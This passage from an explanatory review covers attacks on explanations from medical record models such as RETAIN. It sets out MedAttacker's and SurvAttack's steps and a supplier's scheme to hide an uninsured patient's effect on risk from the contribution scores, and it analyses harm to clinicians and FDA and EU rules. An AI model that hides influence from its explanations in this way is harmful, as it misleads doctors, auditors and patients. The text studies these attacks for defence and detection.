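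Results from other kinds of model are mixed. *Attention Without Grounding* (2026) tested whether the areas highlighted in heatmaps from medical image-and-text models matched radiologists' markings, and whether covering those areas changed the output. Every image-and-text model failed at least one test, while ordinary classifiers trained on chest X-rays passed them all.

*CVTA* (2026) reached a more favourable conclusion about a new model for irregularly timed measurements. The test involved setting the weights of the three most attended variables to zero, rescaling the rest, and measuring the change in prediction error. Doing the same with the three least attended variables had almost no effect, and *CVTA* concludes that the weights are faithful. This is evidence that the model makes little use of variables with small weights, but it doesn't show that the weights would stay the same if someone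 edited the data or trained the model to mislead.

### What the debate means for RETAIN

Jain and Wallace cite RETAIN as an example of the claim that attention makes a model interpretable, but they compared bare attention weights. RETAIN's contribution scores combine the attention weights with the recorded value, its embedding and the output weights, and they add up to the logit minus the bias. A visit with a large attention weight can still get small scores if its measurements barely affect the output.

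In this respect, RETAIN already resembles gradient-weighted attention. If the variable-level attention is held fixed, the gradient of the logit with respect to $\alpha_j$ is $s_j$, the total that visit $j$ would add with all the attention. Multiplying the weight by its gradient gives

$$
\alpha_j\frac{\partial z}{\partial\alpha_j}=\alpha_j s_j=\sum_k\omega_{j,k}
$$

which is exactly the sum of the visit's contribution scores. RETAIN also applies its attention to embedded measurements instead of hidden states, so the main reason that Jain and Wallace give for distrusting attention in recurrent models, and that Jin and colleagues repeat in their survey of healthcare models, doesn't apply directly to the contribution scores.

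RETAIN could still fail the test in which attention weights are swapped. The invented patient in the worked example had visit-level attention weights of 0.25 and 0.75. In the next table, the two weights are swapped and everything else stays the same.

| Contribution score | Original weights | Swapped weights |
|---|---|---|
| Heart rate, visit 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
| Creatinine, visit 1 | 0.20 | 0.60 |
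| Heart rate, visit 2 | 1.08 | 0.36 |
| Creatinine, visit 2 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Risk | 69% | 66% |

The main reasons move from the second visit to the first, while the risk changes by only three percentage points. But the trained network would not perform the calculation in the right-hand column for this record, so that column proves little about the left-hand one. Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection applies here in full.

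The objection to swapped weights doesn't apply to the attack by Razmi and colleagues, because the trained attention networks compute the new weights from the edited record. Their result is therefore stronger evidence that a deployed model's explanation can be changed. Like the adversaries, however, it doesn't show that the explanation of the original record was uninformative. The evidence for that comes from tests on unedited records, such as the test on synthetic data in which Tonekaboni and colleagues found poor rankings.

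A supplier might also train RETAIN to give misleading explanations. Offsetting a tiny attention weight with a huge embedding would be visible in the contribution scores, because they include both. But the scores leave out a measurement's effect on the attention weights, so a supplier could hide some of the measurement's influence there.

Suppose the invented patient's record also includes a column for insurance, with 1 for uninsured and 0 for insured. The supplier gives this column its own coordinate in the embedding and sets that coordinate's output weight to zero. The contribution score for insurance is then zero for every patient. The attention networks still receive the embedding, so the attention weights can depend on insurance. Here, the networks halve the variable-level attention on heart rate at visit 2 when the patient is uninsured.

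| | Insured | Uninsured |
|---|---|---|
| Contribution of insurance | 0 | 0 |
| Contribution of heart rate, visit 2 | 1.08 | 0.54 |
| Sum of all scores | 1.78 | 1.24 |
| Risk | 69% | 56% |

Being uninsured lowers the predicted risk by 13 percentage points, but the explanation gives insurance no role. Every score in the explanation is still an accurate part of the sum that produces the prediction. The example shows only that RETAIN's structure permits this, and no published experiment appears to have trained RETAIN to do it while keeping its accuracy on real records. Ordinary training could also produce a milder version by accident.

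A hospital could detect this trick by changing only the insurance entry and running the model again. If the predicted risk changes while the insurance score stays at zero, the explanation omits insurance's effect on the prediction. The hospital doesn't need access to the model's parameters for this check, but someone has to suspect the right column or test them all.

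## What a false explanation could do in patient care

Suppose the invented patient's heart is racing because she has a blood clot in her lung. If the explanation lists her heart rate first, her doctor might look for the cause. If an edit puts creatinine first without changing the predicted risk, her doctor may start with kidney tests. The doctor may also put off the scan that would find the clot, because it usually needs an injected dye that many doctors hesitate to give to patients with failing kidneys.

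The hospital's checks on predictions would miss a false explanation. If the attack preserved the probability as well as the class, the same alerts would go off, and an audit of the model's accuracy would give the same result. RADAR, which also checks the record itself, can miss about two thirds of the edited records.

A false explanation could also change how much a doctor trusts the model. If a badly built model relied on something irrelevant, an edited explanation could hide this by listing a plausible medical reason first. An attacker could also attach an absurd reason to a good model's correct warning, so that the doctor dismisses it.

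### What the doctor would find in the chart

A false creatinine value in the hospital's own record may make a doctor worry about the patient's kidneys even if the model's explanation doesn't list it, so part of the harm comes from the value itself. The explanation adds to the harm when it highlights that value, out of hundreds, as the reason for the risk.

Razmi and colleagues edited the prepared table, not the hospital's record, so the chart stays correct and a doctor who looks up the creatinine finds a normal value. The mismatch might expose the attack, but a trusting doctor could assume that the model has found something subtle.

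| What the attacker edits | What the doctor finds in the chart | How the hospital could catch it |
|---|---|---|
| The highlighted value, in the hospital's record | The false value | Repeat the test or ask the laboratory |
| The highlighted value, in the prepared table | The true value, which doesn't fit the explanation | Compare the explanation with the chart |
| Some other value, in the prepared table | The true value, which fits the explanation | Prepare the table again and compare |

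### Harm to research

Some researchers read explanations as evidence about disease. Razmi and colleagues mention that explaining a model can help researchers discover new biomarkers, or measurable signs of disease. They cite work that used heatmaps to find the parts of a retinal photograph associated with early eye disease. If someone tampered with the explanations, researchers could spend years studying the wrong risk factor.

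An attacker would usually have to edit many records to distort a study's findings, because researchers average over patients. The edit to the invented patient raises the score of her latest creatinine reading by 0.54. The same increase in 10 patients in a study of 1,000 would raise the average score by only 0.0054. In a study of 20 patients with a rare disease, editing five records would raise it by 0.135, which could change the ranking of risk factors. A corrupted data feed or a model that its supplier trained to mislead would be a greater danger to large studies, since either could affect every patient.

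Researchers can also draw wrong conclusions from explanations that nobody has altered. Jin and colleagues caution against reading attention as a direct measure of how much each input contributes to a medical prediction. Even RETAIN's contribution scores describe how the model calculates its prediction, not what causes death. A researcher who finds a surprising risk factor in an explanation should test it with a separate method, which would also protect against most tampering.

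### Who might do it, and why

Nurses, laboratory staff and IT administrators can often write to patient records as part of their jobs. An outsider could take over the data feed that carries readings from the laboratory or bedside monitor to the model. Ye, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *MedAttacker*, point out that companies train models on private data and then offer them as cloud services. The record then has to leave the hospital, which gives an attacker another place to alter it. But this arrangement also keeps the model's parameters from outsiders, and the published attack on RETAIN requires them.

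In *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (2019), Finlayson and colleagues argued that health care gives people strong financial reasons to manipulate algorithms. Some providers already choose the billing codes that pay the most, and insurers use software to check their claims.

Those motives are mostly reasons to change a prediction or a code, and there are fewer situations in which someone would benefit from changing only the explanation. A company that sells kidney tests might profit if a model's explanations cited kidney function more often. A hospital facing a negligence claim might want the stored explanation to support the treatment its doctors chose. These examples are hypothetical, and nobody appears to have documented anyone altering a real patient's data to change a model's explanation.

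Someone who only wants to hurt a patient has easier options, such as falsifying an allergy or a drug dose. An attacker who controls the software could rewrite the list of reasons on the doctor's screen without knowing anything about attention weights. An interpretation attack makes the most sense for someone who can alter the model's input but not its display, and who needs the prediction to stay the same. An attacker might need this if the hospital compares each predicted risk with one from a second model, or if a sudden change in risk would make staff recheck the record.

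### Attacks that need only the model's output

Other attacks on health-record models need much less access. MedAttacker is a black-box method that changes the predicted class by replacing diagnosis codes. It works in three stages:

1. It removes visits and codes from the record and sends the shortened versions to the model, to see which of them most affect the risk.
2. It chooses which codes to attack, favouring the influential ones but trying others too, and learns from the results which choices work best.
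3. For each chosen code, it tries up to 10 substitutes from the same diagnostic category and keeps the one that changes the risk most.

Ye and colleagues tested MedAttacker on insurance claims, allowing at most five replacements within 20 visits. The models they attacked included RETAIN and HiTANet, another attention model for health records. In one case, three replacements lowered HiTANet's prediction of a patient's heart failure risk from 0.70 to 0.33. The next table compares MedAttacker with random replacements and with LAVA, an earlier white-box method, by the share of all test records for which each method turned a correct prediction into a wrong one.

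| Attack on RETAIN | Heart failure | Kidney disease | Dementia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random replacements | 0.97% | 0.59% | 1.26% |
| MedAttacker (sees only the risk) | 8.98% | 8.84% | 14.68% |
| LAVA (sees the gradients) | 12.34% | 10.85% | 11.39% |

Losing access to the gradients therefore weakened the attack only slightly on two tasks and not at all on the third. The attack still failed on most records, although raising the limit from five replacements to 15 increased the success rate against HiTANet from 23% to 31%.

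Ye and colleagues recommend transformers as a defence because the transformer SAnD resisted attacks better than RETAIN on heart failure and dementia. But on kidney disease, MedAttacker succeeded more often against SAnD (12.93%) than against RETAIN.

*SurvAttack* targets models that rank patients by urgency, and it also needs only queries to the model. It can add, remove or replace codes. In the experiments, the models used a hospital's records to predict the time until acute kidney injury. The main measure was the c-index, the share of comparable pairs of patients that a model puts in the right order. When the attack altered the records of all 3,549 test patients, one model's c-index fell from 0.71 to 0.08, so it put most pairs in the wrong order. *SurvAttack* says a patient could lose an intensive-care place to someone whose case is less urgent.

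This result depends on a very capable attacker. The attack sorts patients by the actual time before their injury, which nobody knows in advance, although an attacker might guess it from early medical opinions. Altering all 3,549 records would take nearly 18 hours on the study's hardware, at about 18 seconds per patient.

*SurvAttack* used a neural network, not a doctor, to check whether each altered record still resembled the original. The diagnosis it added most often was a heart attack, in 12.4% of adversarial attacks. A doctor treating the patient would probably question that diagnosis.

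Neither method tries to change an explanation. A black-box interpretation attack would need the software to return the contribution scores as well as the risk, but software that shows doctors the scores already returns them. The attacker could then estimate the gradients by changing one cell at a time and measuring how the scores change. For a table of 912 cells, each estimate would take 913 queries, including one for the unchanged record. The attack on RETAIN ran for up to 1,000 cycles, so even with one estimate per cycle, it could take about 913,000 queries for a single patient.

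Restricting the edits to the last six hours, where they tend to fall, would cut the number of requests to about 115,000. A hospital could easily notice that many requests about one patient. A search like MedAttacker's might need far fewer if it rewarded changes that bring the explanation closer to the target, but nobody appears to have tried this.

### Whether explanations change clinicians' decisions

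A false explanation can mislead a doctor only if the doctor pays attention to it. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) reports the largest relevant experiment, which tested whether explanations help hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants from 13 American states notice a biased model. According to The Hospitalist, a publication for hospital doctors, the researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see predictions with explanations and 231 to see predictions alone. Each clinician read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether they had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The explanations were image-based rather than contribution scores from a health record.

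The charity Patient Safety Learning (2023) summarises a study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy rose by 4.4 percentage points over the baseline when they saw an ordinary model with its explanations. Accuracy fell by 11.3 points when they saw a systematically biased model, and explanations did not offset the loss. The biased models' explanations highlighted irrelevant features, such as low bone density in patients over 80, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

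In this experiment the predictions were wrong and the explanations gave useful warnings. An interpretation attack instead leaves the prediction unchanged and makes the explanation misleading, so the results don't measure the harm from such an attack. They do suggest that many clinicians follow a prediction without using its explanation to check it. An attacker might therefore gain little by hiding a bad model's reasons, because clinicians often miss them even when they are on the screen.

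Smaller studies also found that explanations had little effect on accuracy. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* describes a test in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with the model's prediction, and 88.5% with the prediction and a SmoothGrad explanation. The gain from adding the explanation was not statistically significant.

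*Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* reports a more favourable result, but its participants saw only correct advice, so the study can't show what they would have done with a false explanation.

He, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes*, came closest to testing a false explanation in patient care. Their model recommends insulin doses for hospital patients with type 2 diabetes, and a separate post-hoc method explains each dose. A hospital in Shanghai has used the system since December 2022. Doctors there see the ten most important reasons for a dose only if they click a button, so a doctor who doesn't click would not see a false explanation.

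Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases under three conditions, at least a week apart. He et al. compared the clinicians' choices with those of three specialists.

| Help from the model | Average error, in units of insulin | Average confidence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.14 | 7.18 |
| Recommended dose | 1.01 | 7.79 |
| Recommended dose and explanation | 0.89 | 8.49 |

The improvement from 1.01 to 0.89 was not statistically significant. The combination of dose and explanation was significantly better than no help, mainly because of the four junior clinicians. Every clinician apparently went through the conditions in the same order, so some of the gain may have come from practice.

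In a further test with 10 cases, He and colleagues kept the recommended doses but replaced the explanations with false ones. They made these by shuffling the contributions among the inputs, and experts checked that none of the results made medical sense. The clinicians did not know about the change. The system's benefit shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for the junior clinicians.

This is the best available evidence that a false explanation can do harm when the recommendation stays the same. However, the main result is a score that combines the accuracy of the dose with the clinician's confidence. A clinician who noticed that the explanation made no sense and became less confident would lower the score without choosing a worse dose, and some loss of confidence would be reasonable. The explanations were also deliberately absurd, whereas the attack on RETAIN can copy the explanations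 of real patients. Clinicians might find these harder to recognise as false and be more willing to act on them. A direct test would give clinicians the same records and predicted risks, with either the original or the altered explanation, and compare the treatments they choose.

If most clinicians ignore explanations, an interpretation attack poses little danger to most patients, but explanations would also do little to help clinicians catch bad predictions. Any harm would fall mainly on patients whose clinicians, perhaps junior ones, do use explanations, and on researchers or auditors who study the explanations afterwards. The studies also report averages, which could show no significant change even if treatment changed a lot for a few patients.

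### What the rules ask for

In the United States, a program that supports medical decisions can avoid regulation as a medical device if it meets four criteria. The fourth requires that a health professional can independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software. *Clinical Decision Support Software*, guidance from the Food and Drug Administration, explains how the agency interprets these criteria. The current version dates from 29 January 2026 and is not legally binding.

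This version of the FDA's guidance replaced one from 6 January, which had replaced the 2022 guidance. According to *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026), an article by the law firm Covington, the January revision relaxed the approach to software that gives a single recommendation. The FDA now intends not to enforce device requirements for such software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

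A model like the one in the attack would probably not be exempt from regulation as a device. The FDA still treats software as a device if it predicts death in hospital from near-real-time measurements and aims to guide an immediate escalation of care. It also considers software for urgent decisions to fail the fourth criterion, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the reasons. Displaying contribution scores would not make the software meet that criterion.

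For software that could meet the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends describing in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. It also recommends telling the clinician about missing, corrupted or unexpected input values. Such warnings would help with RETAIN's prepared table, where a doctor can't otherwise tell a real reading from a filled-in average. But an attacker could choose values that don't look unexpected, and none of the recommendations for this criterion calls for testing explanations under attack. The guidance doesn't set out the other requirements for software that counts as a device.

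The European Union's AI Act deals with explanations and tampering in separate articles. Article 13 requires providers of high-risk systems to make them transparent enough for users to interpret the output and use it properly. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of certain decisions that significantly affect them. This right applies to a list of uses that includes emergency patient triage but not medical devices in general. The explanation concerns the system's role in the decision, which is much broader than a set of contribution scores.

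Article 15 requires high-risk systems to resist attempts by outsiders to alter their "use, outputs or performance", and it mentions inputs designed to cause a model to "make a mistake". A conventional adversarial example clearly fits that description, but an interpretation attack might not, because the prediction doesn't change. A regulator could argue that an explanation on a doctor's screen is one of the system's outputs, but Article 13 refers to information that explains an output, which suggests that an explanation is not itself an output. None of the three articles explicitly requires anyone to test explanations under attack.

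The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, July 2026). The later date is for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules, and the original Act placed medical devices in that group.
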